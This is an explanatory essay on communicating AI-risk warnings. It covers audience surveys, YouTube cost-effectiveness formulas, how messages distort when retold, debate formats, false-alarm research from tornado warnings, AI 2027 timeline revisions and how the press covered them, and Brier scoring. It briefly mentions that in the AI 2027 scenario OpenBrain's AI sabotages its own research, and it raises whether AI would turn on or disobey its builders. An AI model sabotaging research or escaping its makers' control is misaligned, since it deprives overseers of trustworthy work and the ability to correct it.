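| Earlier exposure to the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
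| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. All the groups gave similar estimates beforehand, so the difference came from the talk. One explanation is that people who had already heard the argument learned nothing new from it. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may also have got more out of the objections, such as the point that AI trained on human writing might understand human goals better than earlier designs would have. But only two of the ten experts changed their estimates, so this suggestion is little more than a guess.

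Newcomers' confidence also rose the most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. Kestin and Soares interpret this rise as a sign that people really updated their beliefs. It could equally be a sign that listening to one fluent speaker for an hour makes people more confident than what they learned justifies.

The study had no comparison group, and one of its two authors was the speaker. People answered the same question before and after the talk on the same evening. When they answered the second time, Soares had just told them that everyone would die, and some may have felt pressure to agree even though the survey was anonymous. Forty people who answered before the talk did not answer after it, and they may include people who were unimpressed. The question also asked people to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded", so 70% is not the audience's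 estimate of what will happen. No follow-up survey a month later has been reported.

An older study, *Paper Summary* (2023), compared videos with articles. Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch campaign group, ran ten surveys that year, each of 50 Americans or Dutch people. Each group read an article or watched a video warning about AI. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised it 4.8 points more than articles did, a statistically significant difference.

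Famous speakers, rather than the video format, may explain the difference. The videos featured Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, while the articles came from Salon, Vox and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Georgiadis measured "awareness" by asking people to list likely causes of human extinction before and after. On average 40% moved AI up their list or added it, which is unsurprising because they had just read or watched a warning about AI and extinction. Georgiadis counted people who moved AI down the same as people who didn't change.

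The study is now mainly of historical interest. At about that time, the same group found that more than 90% of people didn't mention AI when asked for the three most likely causes of extinction, but few audiences today would be new to the idea that AI could cause it. The study also found that people trusted mainstream media more than YouTube channels. If that still holds, a channel with millions of views may have trouble convincing viewers who don't already follow it.

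### Putting a price on a minute of attention

Most of these videos depend on donors, who want to know which to pay for. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, answers this kind of question for global health by estimating what each donated dollar achieves. In *Early work on “GiveWell for AI Safety”* (2025), Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried to do the same for YouTube channels. They multiply six numbers and then divide by the cost:

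value = views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

The first three give the minutes people spent watching, and the others are weights. Audience is 1 for an average person anywhere in the world and higher for viewers with more influence. The suggested weight could reach a billion if the only viewer were the American president. Fidelity is how well the video gets an important message across, compared with an average Robert Miles video. If a donor would swap four minutes of a video for one minute of a Miles video, its fidelity is 1/4. Alignment measures, from −1 to 1, how closely the message matches what the donor wants people to hear.

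Abramovitch estimated that people had watched Miles's own channel for about 31.6 million minutes, assuming that they saw a third of each video. Public records showed about $300,000 in grants over three years, and Abramovitch extended that rate to ten years to get a cost of $1 million. That makes 31.6 minutes per dollar. By his estimates, a dollar of YouTube advertising buys about 8 minutes of attention, and a dollar spent paying people the world's average wage to watch would buy about 10.

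Miles gets a fidelity weight of 1, because he is the standard, and an alignment weight of 1 if the donor agrees with him completely. Abramovitch and Chen gave his audience a weight of 12, because all of the roughly 50 people they asked about AI safety video makers named him first, and three said they work in the field because of him. Multiplying his 31.6 minutes per dollar by 12 gives about 380 adjusted minutes per dollar, above the 150 to 300 they found for good channels. With the audience weight of 4 that they gave Rational Animations, Miles would score 126, below that range. Trazzi thinks 12 is too high, because people in the field naturally name the first person who made such videos.

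The raw figures are also unreliable. When Abramovitch and Chen couldn't get data from a channel, they assumed that people watch 33% of a video. Trazzi said that viewers watch only 12% of his most popular podcasts, though they watch about 40% of a good 12-minute video of his. The assumption therefore probably makes podcasts look almost three times as good as they are, but it may have little effect on Miles's shorter videos. Trazzi also recalculated the score for his own short clips with corrected viewing data and a lower cost, which raised it from 18 to 389. Abramovitch accepted that he had surely made some mistakes but stood by his cost figure, because he had counted the value of unpaid time for everyone.

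Another objection is that the hundredth minute a person watches probably matters less than the first. Abramovitch answers that nobody changes career because of a one-minute video. Both may be right, since the first minute might achieve almost nothing, the next twenty a great deal and the next hundred not much. A formula that only multiplies gives every minute the same value.

Trazzi would rather count what viewers do. In May 2025 the YouTube channel Siliconversations released a video made solely to get people to email their representatives about AI. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, a rate of at least 2.5%. At that rate, the 1.4 million views of Rational Animations' film with ControlAI would have produced 35,000 emails, but the film led to many fewer emails than the Siliconversations video. A specific request evidently matters more for action than the size of the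 audience, which fits the research on efficacy. Floyd's film ended with links to organisations, but a commenter on its launch announcement, *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, still felt "there's nothing I can do".

Neither method measures understanding. A viewer can email a senator without being able to explain the bill, or watch for an hour without following the argument. The alignment weight makes this worse because it rewards agreement with the donor. If a debate gives half its time to the donor's view and half to the exact opposite, the halves score 1 and −1, so the debate is valued at zero however much its viewers learned. Abramovitch and Chen acknowledge that this weight is the most subjective, and they invite readers to enter their own. A donor who wanted to inform people could instead pay for a short quiz a week later that asks viewers to state the argument and the best objection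 to it.

*We're Not Ready for Superintelligence* cost about $160,000, including staff time, and people watched it for 1.4 million hours, so each hour of viewing cost about 11 cents. Its makers guess that an hour of watching is worth between 1/300 and 1/3 as much as an hour spent reading their website. With that much uncertainty, donors can use these figures to judge whether a channel gets viewing time cheaply, but not how much good the viewing does.

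### What people pass on

Many people learn the contents of a podcast or book from a friend. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, has described how this can go wrong. If you want to persuade a friend that AI will soon be extremely powerful and that building it carelessly would be dangerous, you start with the power, because your friend won't care about the danger without it. The power is also easier to understand, so it may be the only part your friend remembers. The friend then decides that the right country or company had better build it first, and goes to help. Karnofsky says he has seen this happen in several important cases, though he doesn't name them, and he worries about it most among people in and around governments.

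Retelling can separate the idea that AI will be powerful from the idea that whoever builds it might lose control of it. If 90% of people who hear the first idea pass it on, and 60% of those who hear the second do, then after three retellings 73% of the chains still carry the first idea and 22% the second. These numbers are invented, but whenever one idea is easier to repeat, its relative lead grows with each retelling.

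A 2015 experiment by Mehdi Moussaïd, Henry Brighton and Wolfgang Gaissmaier gives some support for this. People passed information about the benefits and harms of an antibacterial chemical along chains of ten. The messages became shorter and less accurate, and people reshaped them to fit what they already thought. Someone who already sees technology as a race with China will probably remember the Chinese spies in *AI 2027* and forget that OpenBrain's own AI sabotaged its research.

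Karnofsky wants to explain the danger of AI in a way that can't become an argument for building it faster. "AI is dangerous" can become one, because dangerous things are often worth having before a rival does. "AI could turn on the people who build it" can't, because building it first would then be no protection. He wants people to understand enough to hold a reasonable position in a detailed argument, not just to repeat a phrase. That is a good goal for long formats, and a much higher standard than the number of views or emails. The short sentence about builders still helps, since it may be all that people remember after the message has been retold a few times.

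### Debate or interview

An interview lets a guest build a case, but a friendly or poorly prepared host may never test it, whereas an opponent in a debate will. In autumn 2026 Scott Alexander publicly challenged Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist who doubts that AI threatens humanity, to debate the subject. Many podcasters, debating societies and influencers offered to host the debate before Pinker had replied.

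Pinker answered with an open letter, saying that in-person debates are confrontational and don't help people find the truth. He set out his arguments in writing instead. Alexander agreed about debates and admitted that finding the truth hadn't been his purpose. He thought Pinker had written dishonourably about AI, and wanted to read Pinker's words back to him on stage and watch him squirm.

The letters that followed gave readers a chance to check the evidence, which is hard to do during a live debate. One of Pinker's arguments was that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity, when any system is good at some problems and bad at others. Alexander replied that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense, and that his case doesn't need a more exact definition. He cited a study in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI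 models' scores on very different tests, and he quoted doubts about further progress that Pinker had expressed in 2019, 2022 and 2023. Readers can look up the study and the quotations. On stage, Pinker would have had seconds to respond to all of it, and the audience couldn't have told whether he was wrong or just needed more time.

The two had argued in writing before. Aaronson (2022), in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, describes emails among himself, Pinker, Alexander, Gary Marcus and others about GPT-3, the model that came before ChatGPT. Pinker and Marcus were more impressed by its blunders, Aaronson and Alexander by its abilities. Because their views are in writing, readers can check who was right about later models.

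Writing has its own disadvantages. Alexander's letter is long and often mocking, and only people who already care about the dispute are likely to finish it. A stage debate draws a crowd and forces each side to face objections it might otherwise ignore. Making a public figure answer for old statements also has some value, though a well-prepared interviewer could do that without an opponent on stage.

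The most prominent live debate on the subject, the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, changed its audience's overall vote very little. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against them. The share of the audience that agreed with the motion fell from 67% before the debate to 64% afterwards, so the sceptics won under the usual rule, which rewards the side that gains votes. The net change of three points could hide larger movements in both directions, and the vote didn't measure whether people understood the disagreement better.

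Kestin's role at Harvard suggests a compromise. He had collected objections beforehand from colleagues and people who work on AI safety. He wasn't trying to win, so he could drop a weak objection and press a strong one. Soares still had the advantage of a guest, since no expert on the other side was there to point out wrong answers. An interview of this kind is probably easier for newcomers to follow than a debate, but people who already know the main arguments may learn more from the debate or the letters.

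## When forecasts change or turn out wrong

Pinker had put his doubts about AI progress in writing, so Alexander could later confront him with them. People who warn about AI also leave a written record. Some of the events they forecast will not happen by the dates they gave, and listeners will then have to decide whether to believe the next warning.

### What false alarms do to trust

Most of the evidence on false alarms comes from tornado warnings. When the US National Weather Service expects a tornado in an area, usually within the hour, it warns people there to take shelter. It counts the warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in that area before the warning expires. About three in four warnings are false alarms, so forecasters have long worried that people will stop heeding the warnings.

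Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, telephoned 804 Americans within about a month of 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010. They compared what people said they had done with the official false-alarm rate in their county over about three years. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have done anything. The estimates imply that a false-alarm rate ten percentage points higher cuts the odds of taking shelter, as opposed to doing nothing, by almost 40%. Yet people had little idea of the rate. About 65% rated false alarms in their area as 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, although more than half of the warnings were false in most places. Only 11% of the calls led to an interview, and the researchers urge caution about the result.

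Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no cry-wolf effect in four surveys of 4,162 adults in the southeastern United States. On average, respondents guessed that 39% of warnings in their area were false alarms. The true average was over 85%, and an area's true rate did not predict whether people there said they had acted on a warning. After a false alarm, people mostly felt relief and gratitude, and they were no angrier than during the warning itself. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to take shelter, perhaps because people who pay close attention to the weather notice more false alarms and also take shelter more often.

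Both surveys rely on what people say they did, whereas *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) uses records of deaths. In places where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people, other things being equal. This evidence is indirect, since nobody recorded whether the victims ignored a warning, but the higher death toll is hard to explain if false alarms do no harm.

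*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) also found a moderate effect of false alarms in a controlled experiment. Each night, 354 students decided whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and a computer's advice. Salting cost money, but an untreated road that froze cost much more. According to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, students followed the advice less often when 38 of its 56 recommendations to salt were false alarms than in a version with nine fewer false alarms. Small reductions in false alarms made no significant difference, but adding the probability of frost improved both compliance and decisions. Using a similar game, *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* found that false alarms did more harm to unequivocal recommendations than to probability forecasts. Combining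 a probability with a recommendation kept most of the benefits of each.

Forecasters can also lose trust by failing to warn of a disaster. In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, a survey of people in tornado-prone areas, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) found that people trusted the Weather Service less if they thought it often missed tornadoes, or if they thought it often raised false alarms. In 1976 the authorities evacuated people living around the Caribbean volcano La Soufrière, and no major eruption followed. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* reports that people later judged this evacuation justified, but that the failure to evacuate before Colombia's Nevado del Ruiz erupted in 1985, killing more than 20,000 people, has drawn lasting criticism.

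It is unclear how much of this applies to a warning about AI. People in tornado country get many warnings from one agency and sometimes see what a real tornado does, so they can learn how seriously to take the warnings. Nobody could learn this from a correct extinction warning, because nobody would survive. A tornado warning also expires within the hour, whereas Hubinger's expires in 2036, when few people will remember it. And sheltering takes a few minutes, while pausing AI development would cost companies billions, so the public may forgive a mistaken AI warning less easily.

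On the other hand, listeners may not distinguish between speakers. Someone who heard warnings from Hinton in 2023, Leike in 2024 and Coxon in 2026 may feel that she has heard three false alarms, although none of the speakers gave a date that has passed. No experiment seems to have tested whether people combine warnings this way.

False alarms are also not necessarily mistakes. If a quarter of tornado warnings come true, each one amounts to a forecast of about 25%, and an accurate forecaster would produce three false alarms for every four warnings. Someone who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe within a decade expects no catastrophe nine times out of ten. A speaker who explains this when giving the warning will be in a much better position if the catastrophe doesn't happen.

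### Three warnings that people misremember

Before 2000, many computer programs stored years as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. Experts warned of failures in banks, power stations and aircraft. American companies and government agencies spent around $100 billion on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January. Many people concluded the danger had been invented.

When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, it can be hard to tell whether people prevented it or it was never going to happen. Some Y2K computer faults did get through, which shows that the problem was real and could do harm. One at a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong estimates of the risk of Down's syndrome. But countries that had prepared much less, such as Italy, also had few problems. Their software may have been simpler, or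 they may have benefited from repairs made by American suppliers, but some of the spending on preparation was probably unnecessary.

A warning about AI could end the same way. If governments restrict the most powerful systems and no catastrophe follows, the people who called for restrictions will say they worked and their critics will say they were pointless. The lack of a catastrophe would fit both claims, so the best evidence would come from places without the restrictions or from faults the restrictions didn't catch.

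*The Limits to Growth*, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in 1972, included a table showing how long known reserves of various materials would last. For oil, the table gave 31 years if consumption stayed constant, 20 years if it kept growing, and 50 years if it kept growing but reserves were five times as large. Critics later quoted the 20-year figure, and the book is often remembered as a failed prediction that the world would run out of oil before 2000. Its computer model showed that population and industry would collapse during the 21st century if nobody changed course. The book stated the assumptions behind its projections, but critics usually left them out.

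In climate research, the confusion started partly with the scientists themselves. RCP8.5 had the most warming of four pathways that scientists prepared around 2011 for use in climate models, and it assumed that the world would burn about five times as much coal by the end of the century. Its developers used the phrase "business as usual" in describing it, and many later studies and news reports presented it as what would happen without new policies. In 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that this was misleading, because existing policies already pointed to about 3°C of warming rather than nearly 5°C. Scientists had good reasons to study an extreme case, but presenting it as the default alarmed some readers more than the evidence justified and gave others an excuse to dismiss climate research altogether.

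### How the dates in AI 2027 moved

The year in the title of *AI 2027* caused a similar problem, because it was its authors' most likely year and not their median. In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland lists his and Kokotajlo's medians for AGI going back several years, some of the early ones reconstructed from other forecasts. He uses AGI to mean AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks, which is a stricter definition than Alexander's.

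| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 (Kokotajlo), 2021 (Lifland) | About 2070 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

In the nine months after publication, both men therefore moved their dates later, Kokotajlo by about two and a half years and Lifland by about three and a half. In January 2026 newspapers reported this as a retreat, the Guardian under the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". According to the AI Futures Project, several articles compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the median of the new one, which made the change look bigger than it was.

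Coverage became less accurate as other outlets retold the story. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian retelling of the Guardian article, kept the point that 2027 had been only the most likely date, but its headline said that the end would come later and that AI would no longer destroy the world soon. The headline of Croatian outlet Bug's *Predviđao je da će AI uništiti čovječanstvo do 2027* said that Kokotajlo had predicted AI would destroy humanity by 2027 and had now changed his mind. But even in the race ending of *AI 2027*, people die in 2030. A subheading in the Bug article says that AI destruction is no longer predicted, apparently because the update gave no date for it.

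Some critics made better use of the revision. Malcolm Murray, an AI risk expert quoted by Antena 3, said that many people had pushed back their dates as they saw how uneven AI's abilities were, and that the "enormous inertia" of the real world would delay any total change. The blog Second Thoughts examined the scenario authors' early assessment of their own predictions, which put progress at 65% of the scenario's speed. Much of that figure came from test scores and data center construction. AI's contribution to speeding up research, which drives the whole plot, was only 17% of what they had predicted. This was a serious objection, because a scenario can be right about data center construction and still be wrong about what the data centers make possible. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken its forecast.

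The forecast dates then moved back toward the present. In April 2026, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028 for when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than its AI. Lifland made a similar change. In August, both forecasts moved slightly earlier again.

The largest change came in November. METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks and estimated that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*.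 Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had implied a less than 4% chance of reaching that speed by November. They now expect that in 2027 a company will probably be able to replace all its human researchers with AI, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all office work will arrive before 2028.

The evidence for this change is weaker than its size suggests. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data from METR's report, calling it proprietary. Two weeks later OpenAI published more detailed figures, and on a similar measure it found only a small increase in its own rate of progress. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, argued in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that earlier dates were right but some people were overreacting. He put the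 chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and advised people to make plans that would work whether or not it happened.

Lifland and colleagues titled their update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". In the text, they write "likely" and assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, though they urge governments and companies to do so. Readers who see only the title get a flat prediction, as many readers of *AI 2027* did. If they get the pause they want and 2027 passes without an intelligence explosion, their forecast may look like a false alarm, as warnings about the year 2000 computer bug did.

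### Forecasts that were too slow

AI has also repeatedly advanced faster than forecasters expected. In July 2025 models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Kestin and Soares note that this was more than a decade ahead of the 2021 predictions on Metaculus, a site that combines forecasts from many people. By November 2026 Mother Jones was describing the leading models as superhuman at mathematics.

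People who worried about AI also underestimated how fast it would progress. By early 2022 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who now sits on OpenAI's board, had put the chance of an AI winning Olympiad gold by 2025 at no more than 8%, while Yudkowsky had put it at 16% or more. Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but both thought the event unlikely.

By his own account, Lifland discounted early dates in 2021 because he thought that people who go into AI safety are biased towards them. This was a reasonable suspicion, and critics say something similar about Anthropic employees today. But he then found that he had badly underestimated progress on two standard tests, one of them in mathematics, and moved his median from 2060 to around 2050. By the time *AI 2027* came out, his median had fallen to 2031. We can know that a group is biased without knowing how large the bias is, or whether the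 group is still closer to the truth than everyone else.

A series of revisions can also reveal a mistake that no single revision shows. If forecasters respond correctly to new evidence, nobody should be able to guess which way their forecasts will move next. Kokotajlo's medians fell from about 2070 to 2027 between 2018 and 2022 without once moving later, which suggests that his first estimate was much too late and that he was slow to correct it. Since early 2025 his medians have moved in both directions. That is healthier, but shifts of years within a few months may mean he now reacts too strongly to each piece of news.

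Forecasts that underestimate AI progress attract less attention than false alarms. When a predicted disaster doesn't happen on time, anyone can see that the forecast was wrong. When a milestone arrives ten years early, people talk about the milestone, and few look up who had said it was far away. Newspaper readers could easily believe that AI forecasters have mostly exaggerated, even though many published forecasts of what AI could do have been too cautious. This doesn't show that forecasts of catastrophe are also too low, since AI that advances faster than expected could still be controllable.

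### Scoring a forecast

The usual way to check a forecast is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950. For an event that either happens or doesn't, it is

score = (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. On the Olympiad question, Christiano's 8% scores (0.08 − 1)², or about 0.85, and Yudkowsky's 16% scores about 0.71. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe, so exaggerating or playing safe doesn't help them.

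Suppose someone gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years. If no catastrophe happens, their Brier score, which runs from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), is (0.1 − 0)², or 0.01. If one does happen, it is (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81. Someone who had said 0.1% would score 0.000001 if no catastrophe happened, which is only about 0.01 better than the first forecaster, and someone who had said 0% would do slightly better still.

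A quiet decade is only weak evidence against a forecast that gave a 10% chance of catastrophe in those ten years. Suppose a listener thinks that a forecaster who said 10% and another who said 0.1% are equally likely to be right. The first gave a quiet decade a 90% chance and the second gave it 99.9%. After ten quiet years, the listener should put the odds between the two forecasts at 0.9 to 0.999, so her belief in the 10% figure should fall from 50% to about 47%. It would therefore be wrong for a newspaper to declare the warning refuted, or for a campaigner to say that the decade provided no evidence.

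Dates for AI milestones are easier to test because forecasters give them higher probabilities. Alexander put the chance of AGI by 2027 at 25%. He will score 0.06 if it hasn't arrived by the end of that year and 0.56 if it has. His 50% for 2034 and 75% for 2045 can be scored in turn. One person's dates are still a small sample, and they overlap, since AGI in 2027 would settle all three.

### Which remedies work

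Publishing dated revisions lets readers compare a forecaster's estimates over time, so anyone who doubts a headline about Kokotajlo can look up what he said and when. But each revision becomes a news story, and moving a predicted date later looks like an admission of failure. Experiments on weather forecasts give some reassurance. In *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts*, Burgeno and Joslyn (2023) showed people an original and a revised snow forecast and asked them to decide whether to close schools. Inaccurate forecasts lowered people's trust, but revising a forecast did not. However, people expect a weather forecast to change as the storm gets closer, and they may not think of AI forecasts in the same way.

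A revision should give the same statistic for the same event as the original, with the old figure next to the new one. AI Futures Project admits it hadn't made its old medians or its new most likely year prominent, which made the newspapers' mistake easier to make. A revision should also include the evidence that caused the change, because "we corrected an error in our model" and "AI progress slowed down" have very different implications for the reader.

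Naming signposts in advance makes it harder for forecasters to explain away a miss. In the *AI 2027* scenario, China has gathered its AI companies into one national project by mid-2026. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* reports that this did not happen, and that the scenario's worst numerical error was about how much the public would care about AI. The update suggests that the measure of public concern may have been a poor one, since AI did seem more prominent than a year earlier. That may be right, but every forecaster is tempted to blame the measure after a miss. The remedy is to settle in advance what to measure, who will measure it and how. The dispute over METR's estimate shows why, since the public has to judge how much AI speeds up AI research from a redacted report about one company and a differently designed study by another.

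Forecasts of smaller related events, such as the lesser AI disasters that AIRO covers, can be scored much sooner than forecasts of extinction, and Harford thinks we might learn something about larger risks from such losses. Forecasters can also make many of these smaller forecasts at once. If a forecaster gives 50 separate events a 10% chance each, about five should happen. If the forecasts are accurate and the events are independent, the chance that none happen is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so if none do, the forecaster has almost certainly been exaggerating.

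AI accidents are unlikely to be fully independent, since one bad model or one new law could affect all of them, so 50 accidents may provide only as much evidence as ten independent ones. The link from small disasters to large ones is also uncertain. Someone may predict cyberattacks very well and have no insight into whether a superintelligence would obey its makers. Small disasters can even make a large one less likely, because engineers learn what to fix and governments have a reason to act. Aircraft crashes have made flying safer in this way. A good record on small events is therefore a weaker reason to listen to a forecaster about extinction than about next year's cyberattacks.
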